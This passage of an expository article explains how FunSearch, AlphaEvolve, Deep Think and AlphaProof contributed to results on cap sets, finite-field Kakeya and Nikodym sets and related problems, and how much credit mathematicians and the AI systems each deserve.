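| Tyrrell, 2022 | built up from I(11, 7) | 56,232 | 2.21802 |
| FunSearch, 2023 | I(12, 7) | 504 | 2.21844 |
| FunSearch, 2023 | I(15, 10), symmetric | 450 | 2.21949 |
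| FunSearch, 2023 | A(24, 17), symmetric, 237,984 recipes | 576 | 2.22023 |

Admissible sets are hard to find. In I(12, 7), every choice of seven positions occurs once, so the supports are fixed and condition 1 holds automatically. But each of the 5,544 non-zero entries can be 1 or 2, and condition 2 has to hold for all 82 million triples of recipes. Tyrrell used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a consistent set of yes-or-no choices, and got as far as I(11, 7). Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of a modern solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each, but none found an I(12, 7), even with restrictions that Tyrrell had devised to make the search easier.

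### The symmetry that readers noticed

The first program for I(12, 7) has a loop with four conditions. To understand it, the team read it and also used FunSearch to make it clearer. They added a small penalty to the score, equal to a millionth of the number of vectors that were left out of the admissible set despite ranking above a vector inside it. They reasoned that a priority function is easier to interpret if it describes the set directly and leaves less for the greedy procedure to filter out. The penalty is always below 1, so a larger set always scored higher.

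The resulting function was longer, with nine conditions instead of four, but it helped the team see the pattern. The usual preference for short code would therefore have worked against clarity here. The penalty doesn't measure whether a person can follow a program, but it was a better proxy for that than length.

The function uses the position i, numbered from 0 to 11, only through its remainder when divided by 4, and every condition compares entries whose positions differ by 4 or 8. The twelve positions therefore fall into four groups of three: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. Rotating the entries within a group leaves the priority unchanged.

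This did not prove anything about the admissible set, because the greedy procedure could have kept one vector and skipped its rotated copy. The team checked the 792 recipes and found that rotating any group leaves the set unchanged. They call such admissible sets symmetric.

They then guessed that large symmetric sets might exist in other dimensions, and rewrote the fixed part of the program to search only for these. Each group of three entries becomes a single symbol. Up to rotation there are 11 possible groups, but four, such as (1, 1, 2), cannot occur in a symmetric admissible set, which leaves seven symbols. A recipe with 24 entries becomes a word of eight symbols. There are about 5.8 million such words, compared with 282 billion vectors of 24 entries. Adding one word to the set can add as many as 2,187 recipes.

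The team found that full-size symmetric sets exist for 3, 6, 9 and 12 positions with every possible number of non-zero entries. They then found a full-size I(15, 10), a partial A(21, 15) that gives a bound of 2.2200, and a partial A(24, 17) that gives 2.2202. The partial A(24, 17) contains 237,984 of a possible 346,104 recipes. A full-size set would give about 2.2217 by the same formula.

### Has anyone explained why the symmetry helps?

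The symmetry leaves far fewer candidates to search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also prove a theorem that makes the restricted search reliable. If the words meet two conditions, similar to those for admissible sets, expanding them always gives a valid admissible set. Part of the proof is a check of 49 combinations of symbols, which they call routine but tedious without a computer.

That does not explain why large admissible sets with this symmetry exist. Requiring the symmetry could easily have excluded all the large sets, and the paper gives no mathematical reason why it does not. The team does remark that symmetric sets take less information to specify, but only to explain why FunSearch tends to find them.

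A reason could be valuable because it might lead to a rule for every dimension. Tyrrell conjectured that a full-size I(m, w) exists for all m and w with m > w > 0. Applying I(m, w) directly to the three sets in dimension 6 would then give a cap set of size C(m, w) × 12ᵐ⁻ʷ × 112ʷ. By the binomial theorem, these numbers add up to (12 + 112)ᵐ = 124ᵐ when w runs from 0 to m, so the largest of the m + 1 terms must be at least 124ᵐ/(m + 1). Dividing by m + 1 doesn't affect the growth rate, so the capacity would be at least the sixth root of 124, or about 2.233, which is a much bigger gain than FunSearch's.

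People have found rules of this kind, but not where they would help most. Pelupessy proves that full-size sets with two or three non-zero entries exist in every dimension. For two, the rule is that the first non-zero entry is 1 and the second is 2. But the largest term in the sum above has about 90% of its entries non-zero. The staircase gives a rule for recipes with one zero, and Pelupessy tried to extend it to two zeros. A computer found 256 sets of the intended form with five positions and 131,072 with six, but she found no pattern that continued.

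### What the search missed

Jordan Ellenberg, the cap set expert on the FunSearch team, reports in his conference slides *Machine Learning and Pure Mathematics* that FunSearch seems to learn one symmetry of the cap set problem but not a much larger one. The one it seems to learn is reordering the entries of all vectors in the same way, which turns a cap set into another cap set. The larger symmetry also includes other linear changes, such as replacing the first entry of every vector with the sum of the first two. These changes also turn cap sets into cap sets, because three vectors that sum to zero still do so afterwards. In dimension 8, there are 40,320 ways to reorder the entries and about 2 × 10³⁰ linear changes of the wider kind.

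The choice of coordinates also limits what one can learn from the code. The evolved program for 512 vectors counts zeros and compares entries, and a linear change of coordinates can turn a vector with many zeros into one with none. The same cap set therefore has a huge number of descriptions in terms of supports and reflections, and there is no reason to think the published one is the simplest. A geometric explanation would have to use properties that stay the same under every linear change.

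FunSearch also didn't seem to learn the product rule, which underlies all the capacity bounds. This makes its discovery of the 512-vector set more impressive, but without the rule the system couldn't use its own records to derive a statement about all dimensions. People made that possible by choosing to have it search for admissible sets.

Ellenberg tried to give FunSearch some of his knowledge by starting it from functions he considered well chosen, but this did not improve its performance. He also notes that the search worked only with a very restricted kind of program, which fixes all the priorities in advance and ignores which vectors are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they could not do better by letting the priorities depend on the current set.

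### How much credit does the search deserve?

The most detailed early criticism came from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) calls the discovery of the symmetry the most interesting part of the project, but gives Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for it. The FunSearch paper's supplement credits the team with reading the code and does not single him out. Davis also points out that the language model is never given the problem it is working on. He argues that even a superhuman mathematician in its place would have no opportunity to use its abilities.

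The argument about understanding is convincing, because nothing in the procedure required the model to recognise the symmetry, and the program does not mention it. But the percentage makes the search's contribution look smaller than it was. FunSearch raised the bound from 2.21802 to 2.21844 before anyone used the symmetry. The later rise to 2.22023 was about four fifths of the total, so the human insight contributed more than the first discovery. Even with that insight, the symmetric sets still had to be found. Davis gives figures from the best run for I(15, 10), which he got from a member of the team. The starting function was 1,161 recipes short of the full 3,003. The search was 468 short after 840 calls to the language model and 75 short after 88,548, and it reached full size after 1,732,100.

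The search also found a rare symmetric set. A mathematician who studied a typical full-size I(12, 7) would have found no symmetry to exploit.

Davis grants that the exchange depended on readable code, and says it could not have happened with a system whose internal workings are opaque. This may be too strong. The 792 recipes have the symmetry as well as the program, and the team confirmed it by checking the recipes. Someone with only the list could have used a computer to look for rearrangements of the twelve positions that leave it unchanged, but they would have needed a reason to look, and the code supplied one. Similarly, for the 512 vectors, the idea of counting reflections came from the code, while most of the other conditions came from the vectors.

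Davis also objects to the claim that FunSearch looks for objects with low Kolmogorov complexity. A program of about 40 lines could try every possible set and print the largest cap set in any dimension, given enough time. FunSearch doesn't produce that program, which would be too slow to be useful. The objection is correct for the strict definition of Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. It is weaker against the looser idea the team relied on, that regular objects tend to have short programs that also run quickly.

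FunSearch no longer holds the record for the general lower bound on the capacity. Ellenberg writes in his slides that the mathematician Eric Naslund "recently beat" it, but doesn't give the new value. The best lower bound is now above FunSearch's 2.2202 but still far from the upper bound of 2.756. FunSearch's improvement on Tyrrell's lower bound closed about 0.4% of the gap between that bound and the upper bound.

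## Can an AI system turn its own examples into a general theorem?

FunSearch's cap sets did not lead to an infinite family, and people rather than FunSearch noticed the symmetry that led to further progress. AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode searches directly for a rule that works for every size n. For Kakeya sets in three dimensions, this led to a complete theorem, and AI systems produced the rule, the closed form and the proof. On other problems, the mode produced rules that work reliably only for certain sizes, or programs that run at every size but are hard to analyse.

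### Two problems with known answers

One easy test was the block-stacking problem. The aim is to arrange a stack of n identical blocks of width 1 at the edge of a table so that the top block extends as far out as possible without the stack falling. The largest overhang is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. With four blocks this is 25/24, so the whole top block can hang beyond the table.

To see why, suppose the top k blocks balance on the edge of the block beneath them. The centre of that block is half a width behind the edge, so the centre of gravity of all k + 1 blocks is 1/(2(k + 1)) of a width behind it. The block can therefore stick out that far beyond its support. The top block sticks out by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/6, and so on.

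Georgiev and colleagues disguised the problem as a request for a list of n numbers that maximised a scoring function, which they supplied as code. The function returned the last number in the list, or −1 if the list broke a stability condition. After one or two rounds, AlphaEvolve had a program of the correct form, which computed each position from the positions above it. In the next round, it replaced this step-by-step calculation with the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so the code contained the closed form, which holds for every n.

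This is weaker evidence of learning from examples than it may seem. In the reasoning it wrote alongside the code, the language model derives the rule from the stability conditions by making each one as tight as possible, and does not mention a pattern in the solutions for small n. The problem is also famous enough that the model may have recognised it despite the disguise.

Examples mattered more in Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. An easy arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For n = 2025, the size in the Olympiad question, the easy arrangement uses 4,048 tiles and the minimum is 2,112.

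The team asked AlphaEvolve for a rule that works for every n and showed it the tilings that earlier programs had built for several small n, often encouraging it to extend the pattern. But the evaluator tested the programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares. Some of its programs generated the right tiling directly, while others, in the team's words, "stumbled upon a solution that works" without identifying the principle behind it. When the team ran one program on all values of n, its tilings were optimal for only some of the other sizes. The best tiling for perfect squares differs slightly from the best general one, and programs did not score higher for finding the general one.

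Ellenberg and colleagues saw a similar effect with their version of FunSearch. In one experiment, they looked for small sets of grid points that contain no isosceles triangle but would contain one if any other grid point were added. A function evolved on the 16 × 16 grid did substantially better on even-sized grids than on odd-sized ones. They recommend choosing test sizes that do not all lie in one arithmetic progression.

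The Olympiad problem also requires a proof that no tiling uses fewer tiles, which is harder than finding the tiling and which AlphaEvolve cannot do. Deep Think, a Google system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, had failed to find even the tiling.

### Why fewer examples may help

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve's programs generalised better when its prompts showed earlier solutions only for small n, a pattern they describe as "less is more". They cite block stacking, the Olympiad problem and the work on Kakeya sets as examples.

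The restriction applies only to what the prompt shows, and the team still scored programs on large sizes. They found that results improved significantly when a single experiment covered a whole family of related problems. Showing few solutions and testing on many sizes makes it hard for a program to succeed by storing answers. In search mode, the evolved programs came close to storing answers on the problem of spreading N points over a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. They often checked for particular small values of N one by one and then ran a general optimiser.

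The evidence for "less is more" is fairly weak. In controlled comparisons, the team varied the number of parallel threads and the choice of language model, but not the number of solutions in the prompt. The finding is best read as practical advice from people who ran many experiments.

The advice does not guarantee a rule either. In the Kakeya needle problem, n thin triangles point in n different directions, and the goal is to slide them sideways so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve needed only 5 to 10 steps to beat the areas from a construction by the mathematician Uri Keich, but most of its arrangements looked irregular. The team then asked for short, readable programs that work for every n. The early programs spaced the triangles evenly and adjusted them, and later ones used geometric progressions. None of these programs matched Keich's areas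 for large n.

AlphaEvolve generalised a construction found by a person, Keich, but made progress only after the team put that construction into the prompt. Keich's construction works when n is a power of 2, and it computes each triangle's position from the binary digits of its number. AlphaEvolve extended it to other values of n by adding offsets and weights. The area jumped just after each power of 2 until the team pointed out the jumps and asked for a program without them.

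The Thomson problem is to find the arrangement of N electrons on a sphere that has the least energy. The team scored programs on values of N from 4 to 500. Most of the evolved programs placed the points roughly evenly and then improved their positions by numerical optimisation. Such a program runs for any N, but its output depends on where the optimiser stops, which makes it hard to prove anything about the output for large N.

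### A Kakeya set for infinitely many primes

The finite-field Kakeya problem was much better suited to this approach. It is set in a space of p³ points, where p is a prime. The points are the triples (x, y, z) whose entries are numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic modulo p. A line consists of the p points reached from a starting point by adding multiples of a fixed direction. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and the problem is to find how small such a set can be.

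Bukh and Chao (2021), in *Sharp Density Bounds on the Finite Field Kakeya Problem*, proved that a Kakeya set in three dimensions must have at least p³/(2 − 1/p)² points, which is about a quarter of the space when p is large. Constructions of about that size already existed, so only the smaller terms in the formula remain unknown.

AlphaEvolve found several new constructions in three dimensions. Georgiev and colleagues print one for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Let S be the set of squares modulo p, including 0, which has (p + 1)/2 members, and let g = (p − 1)/4. The Kakeya set is the union of three pieces:

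- K₁ contains the points (x, (r + s)/2 − x² − g, (r − s)/2) for every x and every r and s in S.
- K₂ contains the points (0, y, z) for which y + z² is in S.
- K₃ contains the points (0, y, 0) for every y.

The set looks arbitrary, but a short calculation shows why it contains all the lines it needs. Solving for r and s shows that a point (x, y, z) belongs to K₁ exactly when two quantities are squares modulo p:

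x² + y + g + z and x² + y + g − z.

Now take a direction (1, b, c). The lines in this direction consist of the points (t, bt + β, ct + γ), where t runs from 0 to p − 1 and the constants β and γ are free. On such a line, the two quantities are

t² + (b + c)t + (β + γ + g) and t² + (b − c)t + (β − γ + g).

Each is a quadratic in t, and it is a perfect square for every t if its constant term is the square of half the coefficient of t. Both quadratics meet this condition if the two free constants are β = (b² + c²)/4 − g and γ = bc/2. The quantities are then (t + (b + c)/2)² and (t + (b − c)/2)², so every point of the line belongs to K₁.

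For example, if p = 5 and the direction is (1, 1, 1), then g = 1. Dividing by 2 modulo 5 means multiplying by 3, since 2 × 3 = 1 modulo 5, so β = 2 and γ = 3. The line consists of (0,2,3), (1,3,4), (2,4,0), (3,0,1) and (4,1,2). Along it, the first quantity takes the values 1, 4, 4, 1, 0 and the second takes 0, 1, 4, 4, 1, all of which are squares modulo 5.

The remaining directions have 0 as their first entry. For a direction (0, b, 1), K₂ contains the line of points (0, bt + b²/4, t), because y + z² equals (t + b/2)² at those points. For the direction (0, 1, 0), K₃ is itself a line. Every direction is a multiple of one already covered, so the set is a Kakeya set.

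### Where the exact size comes from

For p = 5, one can count the points by hand. The squares modulo 5 are 0, 1 and 4. Outside the plane x = 0, K₁ has 4 choices for x, 3 for r and 3 for s, which gives 36 points. Inside the plane, K₃ has the 5 points with z = 0. K₂ adds 12 more, with y equal to 0, 3 or 4 when z is 1 or 4, and y equal to 0, 1 or 2 when z is 2 or 3. K₁ also has 9 points in the plane, all already in K₂ or K₃. The plane therefore contains 17 points, and the whole set has 53 of the 125 points in the space. Bukh and Chao's bound implies that any Kakeya set in this space has at least 39 points.

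Georgiev and colleagues give the general size as

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8,

which is 53 for p = 5. They describe the proofs of such formulas as fairly elementary but long counting arguments. For this set, the main steps fit in a few lines, and they also explain the constant g. The argument about lines works for any value of g, but the size of the set depends on it, because g determines how much of K₁ overlaps with the other two pieces.

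Outside the plane x = 0, K₁ has (p − 1)((p + 1)/2)² points. Inside the plane, K₃ covers the p points with z = 0. Among the plane's points with z ≠ 0, K₁ has (p² − 1)/4 and K₂ has (p² − 1)/2, so we still need to count the points that K₁ and K₂ share there.

Write r = m² and s = n². Modulo p, the constant g is the same as −1/4, and with that value one finds that, for a point of K₁ in the plane,

4(y + z²) = (1 + (m − n)²)(1 + (m + n)²).

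The point also belongs to K₂ exactly when this product is a square. Each factor has the form 1 + u². When p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, the expression 1 + u² is known to be zero for 2 of the p − 1 non-zero values of u, a non-zero square for (p − 5)/2 of them, and not a square for the other (p − 1)/2. Counting the pairs of factors whose product is a square, and allowing for different pairs m and n that give the same point, shows that K₁ and K₂ share (p − 1)(p + 7)/8 points with z ≠ 0. The plane therefore contains (5p² + 2p + 1)/8 points, and adding the points outside it gives the formula.

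The calculation also shows that the condition on p is needed for the formula but not for the set. Replacing g with −1/4 modulo p makes the argument about lines work for every odd prime. When p leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, 1 + u² is never zero modulo p, and the same count gives p³/4 + 7p²/8 + p/2 − 9/8. For p = 3, the set contains 15 of the 27 points.

### From the program to a formal proof

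Georgiev and colleagues had more promising constructions than they wanted to check by hand, so they passed the work from one AI system to another:

1. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that build a set for any given prime. The evaluator scored each program by the average size of its sets over many large primes, after adjusting for the size of the space.
2. When a program did well over a large range of primes, the team gave it to Deep Think and asked for an explicit formula for the size of the sets, with a proof.
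3. The team compared the formula with the sizes that the program had actually produced for several primes. A match gave them some confidence in the proof.
4. In one instance, AlphaProof turned the written proof into a formal proof. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The last step worked only when the proof was simple enough. Lean proofs draw on a shared library of mathematics called mathlib, and AlphaProof needed everything the proof relied on to be in it already.

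AI systems therefore found the rule, derived the formula and wrote the proof. People chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and the prompts, and decided which programs to send on. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that encouraging phrases in the prompts, such as "You can do this", seemed to help AlphaEvolve, though the team doesn't know why.

In a discussion among the Lean community (2025), Kim Morrison wrote that people now make conjectures from AI-driven experiments and successfully hand them to AI systems that write Lean proofs. Another participant, Eric Wieser, pointed to the Kakeya result as an example.

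### How new was the Kakeya set?

The theorem improves only slightly on earlier work. Bukh and Chao had described a three-dimensional construction of size p³/4 + 7p²/8, plus an error that grows at most in proportion to p. AlphaEvolve's set has the same two leading terms and no term in p. It therefore does not narrow the main gap between the constructions, where the coefficient of p² is 7/8, and the lower bound, where it is 1/4.

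The older construction also starts with a set of p((p + 1)/2)² points that contains a line in every direction except those parallel to one plane. It then adds a two-dimensional Kakeya set inside a plane parallel to that one, which supplies the missing directions. Bukh and Chao place this second set at random and calculate how much the two sets overlap on average.

AlphaEvolve's set has the same structure. K₁ has p((p + 1)/2)² points, and K₂ and K₃ together form a Kakeya set in the plane x = 0. That planar set has p(p + 1)/2 + (p − 1)/2 points, the smallest number possible when p is an odd prime, according to a theorem of Blokhuis and Mazzocca that Bukh and Chao quote.

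The improvement comes from making the two parts overlap more. Placing the smallest planar set at random gives an average overlap of about (p + 2)²/8 points. AlphaEvolve's choice of g gives (p² + 10p − 3)/8, or about 3p/4 more. For p = 5, AlphaEvolve's construction has 53 points in total, compared with an average of just under 56 for random placement. The older argument shows that some position is at least as good as the average, while AlphaEvolve's rule gives a position that is better than average and easy to write down.

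### Four and five dimensions

The automatic chain failed in four dimensions, where many of the methods that had worked in three no longer did. AlphaEvolve still found constructions in dimensions 4 and 5 for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4.

| Dimension | Size of AlphaEvolve's set | Error term | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 | none | against computed sizes, with a Lean proof in one instance |
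| 4 | p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 | of order p√p | by hand |
| 5 | p⁵/16 + 47p⁴/128 + 177p³/256 | of order p²√p | by hand |

Dimension 4 was difficult because, as Deep Think's proof showed, the size of the set depends on elliptic curves, which are curves with equations such as w² = u³ + au + b. The number of points on such a curve modulo p differs from p by up to about 2√p, and the difference varies irregularly from prime to prime. The three-dimensional count is exact because it involves only expressions like 1 + u², which don't cause this variation.

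Without an exact formula, Georgiev and colleagues could not check Deep Think's result against the computed sizes, since almost any small discrepancy could be part of the error term. The proofs were also too difficult for AlphaProof, so the team had to check them by hand, which they had hoped to avoid.

After trivial changes of variable, the four-dimensional set matches Bukh and Chao's known construction exactly outside a three-dimensional subspace and is fairly similar inside it. In dimensions 4 and 5, the two leading terms are again the same as theirs, and any gain is in the smaller terms, which Bukh and Chao had not tried to optimise. The team thinks someone could have found the four-dimensional set by more traditional trial and error, but it would have taken a long time.

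Georgiev and colleagues say they did not explicitly give AlphaEvolve Bukh and Chao's paper, and they consider the result a great example of the system finding structures with deep number-theoretic properties. However, that paper dates from 2021, so the language model could have learned the construction from its training data. The result shows that AlphaEvolve can produce a correct general rule of this kind, but not whether it worked the rule out from its own examples.

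The chain also did not produce a proof for the related Nikodym sets. Deep Think's argument was only heuristic, so Tao had to write the final proof himself (*New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, 2025).

### Rules that carry over without a proof

Even without a proof, researchers can run a program at new sizes to see how well it does. Ellenberg and colleagues benchmarked their version of FunSearch on three problems, but they tested evolved functions beyond their original sizes on only one, the problem of choosing grid points so that no three form an isosceles triangle.

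The other two were cap sets in dimension 8 and narrow admissible tuples, which are unrelated to the admissible sets used for cap sets. An admissible tuple is a list of integers that, for every prime, misses at least one possible remainder. The aim is to fit as many integers as possible into a given range. FunSearch evolved a function that selects which remainder to remove for each prime. The function could run on any range, but the reported results cover only the integers from 0 to 5,000. The best run kept 582 integers, compared with a record of 672. For cap sets, the best run reached 448 vectors, compared with 512 for the original FunSearch.

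The functions for the isosceles problem did carry over to larger grids, but they set no records there. They generally carried over better when the set of points had to be symmetric, though the best functions with this requirement were only about as good as the one evolved without it on the 9 × 9 grid.

Symmetry helped more on the grids that the functions had evolved on:

| Grid | Largest known set | Without required symmetry | With required symmetry |
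|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 16 × 16 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
| 27 × 27 | 48 | 40 | 44 |
| 32 × 32 | 56 | 46 | 52 |
| 64 × 64 | 110 | 86 | 96 |

The authors reached 96 on the largest grid without symmetry as well, but needed more computation.

Whether a rule carried over also depended on how people set up the search. In another version, the program started with every grid point and removed points in order of priority until no isosceles triangles remained. Choosing which points to remove is mathematically equivalent to choosing which to keep, but the evolved functions did worse on average than removing points at random. A function evolved on the 16 × 16 grid left only 8 points on the 32 × 32 grid.

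People have also used patterns from small grids to guide a search on a large one. The largest sets have 28 points on the 16 × 16 grid and 56 on the 32 × 32 grid, so the team behind PatternBoost, another machine-learning system, guessed that 112 points would fit on the 64 × 64 grid. After months of attempts, they had reached only 110. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best sets probably had close to four-fold symmetry and most of their points near the edge. With this advice, AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points in search mode after a few days. The guess was correct for that grid, but nobody has derived a rule for all n from it.

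### A rule that works at every tested size can still mislead

Testing more sizes, even large ones, is not always enough. In the sum-product problem, one chooses about √p numbers modulo p whose pairwise sums and pairwise products both take as few different values as possible. For N chosen numbers, known constructions keep both counts to about N^1.5. Georgiev and colleagues scored AlphaEvolve's programs on several primes to encourage a general rule.

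AlphaEvolve matched N^1.5, and for primes near a billion its sets did slightly better. The improvement would have been an important discovery if it had continued for larger primes. Deep Think analysed the program and traced the sets to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The program selects those for which a² + b² is below a bound and has no large prime factors, then converts them to numbers modulo p.

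The team then concluded that the improvement probably held only at the sizes tested. The program's method resembles a construction that Erdős and Szemerédi used for ordinary integers, where the larger count grows like N to the power 2 − c/log log N for some constant c. For a prime near a billion, N is about 31,600 and log log N is about 2.3, so the exponent can be well below 2. As N grows, the exponent slowly rises towards 2, which is worse than 1.5, but log log N grows so slowly that a computer could not reach the sizes where this would be obvious. Deep Think described what the program was doing, and people recognised that the advantage would not last.

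### Proof systems and general arguments in 2026

Terence Tao has described a more modest role for AlphaEvolve in proofs than the Kakeya example might suggest. He told Google DeepMind (2026) that such tools let mathematicians quickly look for counterexamples to a possible inequality or confirm what the best objects look like, which improves their intuition and helps them find rigorous proofs more easily.

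In work that led to a January 2026 result, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and two colleagues studied how spheres can sit inside certain geometric spaces called flag varieties. They expected a particular pattern only in the limit, as the degree of the equations goes to infinity, but they found examples where it already appeared at finite degree. According to Quanta Magazine, they worked with two researchers then at Google DeepMind to look for a proof, using Deep Think and another Gemini-based system called FullProof.

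The AI systems proved a simpler case. When the mathematicians read the proof, they saw a structure they had not noticed before and realised how a much more general argument should go. They sketched that argument and gave it to the AI model, which filled in the details.

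## When did people turn an AI's output into a theorem?

Vakil and his colleagues started from a proof that AI systems had written. In other projects, mathematicians started from an object or a program that AlphaEvolve had found. There are also new theorems about AlphaEvolve's finite-field Kakeya sets, but Deep Think wrote the proofs. Among the cases below, an object found by AlphaEvolve became part of a new theorem only once, in a problem about permutations. In the other cases that led to new theorems, AlphaEvolve's output suggested a method or a pattern, or other people solved the problem in a different way.

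### Nikodym sets in three or more dimensions

A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the space has a line through it whose other points all lie in the set. The space has d dimensions, and each coordinate comes from a finite number system with q elements, so there are qᵈ points in total. If q is prime, the number system is the integers modulo q. Mathematicians conjecture that a Nikodym set must contain almost the whole space when q is large, so the question is how many points it can leave out.

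In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's program deleted eight surfaces from the whole space. Each surface consists of the points (x, y, xⁱy) with x and y non-zero, where i is one of ±1, ±2, ±3 and ±4. A surface has about q² points, so the construction leaves out about 8q² points. Georgiev and colleagues call the surfaces complicated and high-degree, and say that Deep Think struggled to analyse them. Tao calls them low-degree, but the ones he lists go up to degree 5.

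Deep Think replaced the 4 with a number that could grow with q, and estimated how many surfaces, k, one could delete. About q² lines run through each point. If a typical line misses a typical surface with probability δ, it misses all k surfaces with probability about δᵏ. At least one line through the point should miss them all as long as q² × δᵏ is well above 1, which allows k to be about 2 log q / log(1/δ).

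The value of δ depends on the degree of the surface. Along a line, the equation of a surface of degree D becomes a polynomial of degree D in one variable, and the line misses the surface when this polynomial has no roots. The probability that it has no roots is close to the share of permutations of D objects that leave no object in its place. This share is 1/2 for degree 2, 1/3 for degree 3 and 3/8 for degree 4, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as D grows. Deep Think used 1/e, which gives 2 log q surfaces.

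People who read this analysis noticed that surfaces aren't needed to get this far. Suppose we delete each point at random with a probability slightly below 2 log q / q. A given line then survives with a probability slightly above 1/q², so every point very probably keeps at least one of its q² lines. This argument is rigorous, and it leaves out as many points as Deep Think's heuristic does.

The team also noticed that degree 2 gives the largest δ. With only quadratic surfaces, the estimate rises from 2 log q surfaces to 2 log q / log 2, or about 2.89 log q. But when they asked Deep Think to reproduce this improvement, it found a flaw. A line through a point of a quadratic surface usually meets the surface a second time, because a quadratic equation with one solution normally has another. The points on the deleted surfaces would therefore have almost no suitable lines. Deep Think proposed that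 the method could not go beyond two surfaces.

Tao got around the flaw with changes that he says did not come from any AI tool. He put a small random share of the deleted points back. For each of the few points that still had no suitable line, he added the missing points of one line. He also stopped deleting surfaces while most points still had more than q surviving lines, and deleted the rest at random. The extra lines kept the errors in his estimates small enough without advanced algebraic geometry. The mathematician Will Sawin then gave a simpler proof of the last step.

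The table gives the number of points left out, as a multiple of qᵈ⁻¹ log q.

| What one deletes | Dimension 3 | Dimension d | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 2 | d − 1 | proved |
| Quadratic surfaces, then random points | 2.44 | (d − 2)/log 2 + 1 | proved by Tao for d ≥ 3 and odd q |
| Quadratic surfaces only | 2.89 | (d − 1)/log 2 | conjecture |

The result in the middle row was new for large primes, among other cases, and shows that purely random sets are not the best possible there. The proof uses none of AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces, but it keeps AlphaEvolve's idea of deleting surfaces and Deep Think's method of counting lines. Tao describes the proofs as "completely human generated", though he also says that the AI-generated explorations and heuristics were instrumental in leading him to the construction.

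### Two dimensions, and a hint about the size

In the plane, the theorem kept more of AlphaEvolve's construction, but the result was not new. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^1.5 points and knew that this is nearly the best possible. AlphaEvolve's programs deleted parabolas, the curves y − x² = s for various constants s. They eventually used three quarters of a natural set of √q constants. Deep Think analysed this construction and showed that it comes within about q^1.25 log q points of the target.

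Tao deleted the parabolas for all √q constants and then put a small random share of the points back. This reduced the error to about q log q. His proof used the AI's output almost unchanged, but it only matched the bound from older constructions. Ferdinand Ihringer then pointed out that the set was a special case of a known construction based on unitals, a type of point set that geometers have studied for decades.

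Georgiev and colleagues also used the planar problem to test the effect of a hint. They first ran AlphaEvolve without one, for values of q that are squares of primes, and it found sets that leave out only about q log q points. When they repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that one could leave out about q^1.5 points, it immediately found sets that leave out a fixed fraction of q^1.5, and eventually several that leave out the full amount. For q = 101² = 10,201, q^1.5 is about 11 times q log q.

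The hint contained a number but no method. A plausible explanation is that AlphaEvolve had been keeping programs that were good only compared with its earlier ones, and the number showed that a different kind of construction must exist. The language model may also have connected the formula with constructions in its training data. The team could give this hint only because other mathematicians had already found the answer. In another run, they gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper on the subject, and it reproduced the paper's complicated construction in code after a few hundred iterations.

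### The arithmetic Kakeya problem

In the arithmetic Kakeya problem, the AI's useful output was a shape. Let X and Y be random numbers that may depend on each other. The problem is to determine how spread out X − Y can be if X, Y and X + Y are not very spread out. Entropy, written H, measures this spread, and equals log N when N values are equally likely. The goal is to find the smallest constant C such that H(X − Y) is never more than C times the largest of H(X), H(Y) and H(X + Y).

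The constant is at most 2, because the pair (X, Y) determines X − Y and has entropy at most H(X) + H(Y). Before AlphaEvolve, the best known lower and upper bounds were 1.77898 and 11/6, or about 1.8333. Any choice of X and Y gives a lower bound. AlphaEvolve searched for good choices, but it raised the lower bound only in the eighth decimal place. It did better on a version of the problem that also limits the entropy of X + 2Y. For that version, Georgiev and colleagues report an increase in the lower bound from 1.61226 to 1.668, with an upper bound of 1.75.

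They then replaced X − Y with X + sY for other fractions s, and asked AlphaEvolve for code that handled hundreds of sets of coefficients at once. The resulting distributions looked like bell curves spread over the points of a grid, which suggested how the constant depends on s. If s is the fraction a/b in lowest terms, the constant is 2 minus a quantity within a fixed factor of 1/log(2 + |a| + |b|). The constant therefore approaches the trivial value of 2 as |a| + |b| grows. The details were to appear in a separate paper by Tao.

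The lower bound in this statement has a short proof that uses an even simpler distribution. Let N be the larger of |a| and |b|, and choose X and Y independently and uniformly from 1 to N. Because a and b have no common factor, different pairs (X, Y) give different values of bX + aY, so X + (a/b)Y has entropy 2 log N. X and Y each have entropy log N, and X + Y takes fewer than 2N values, so its entropy is less than log N + log 2. The constant is therefore at least 2 log N / (log N + log 2), which approaches 2 at the stated rate. For a/b = 100/99, this gives at least 1.738.

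According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's constructions directly inspired the lower bound. The team guessed the matching upper bound and proved it with existing methods. The theorem doesn't depend on the numbers AlphaEvolve found, and the new record for the original constant, an improvement in the eighth decimal place, had no evident role in it. People learned more from comparing the solutions to many related problems than from the record.

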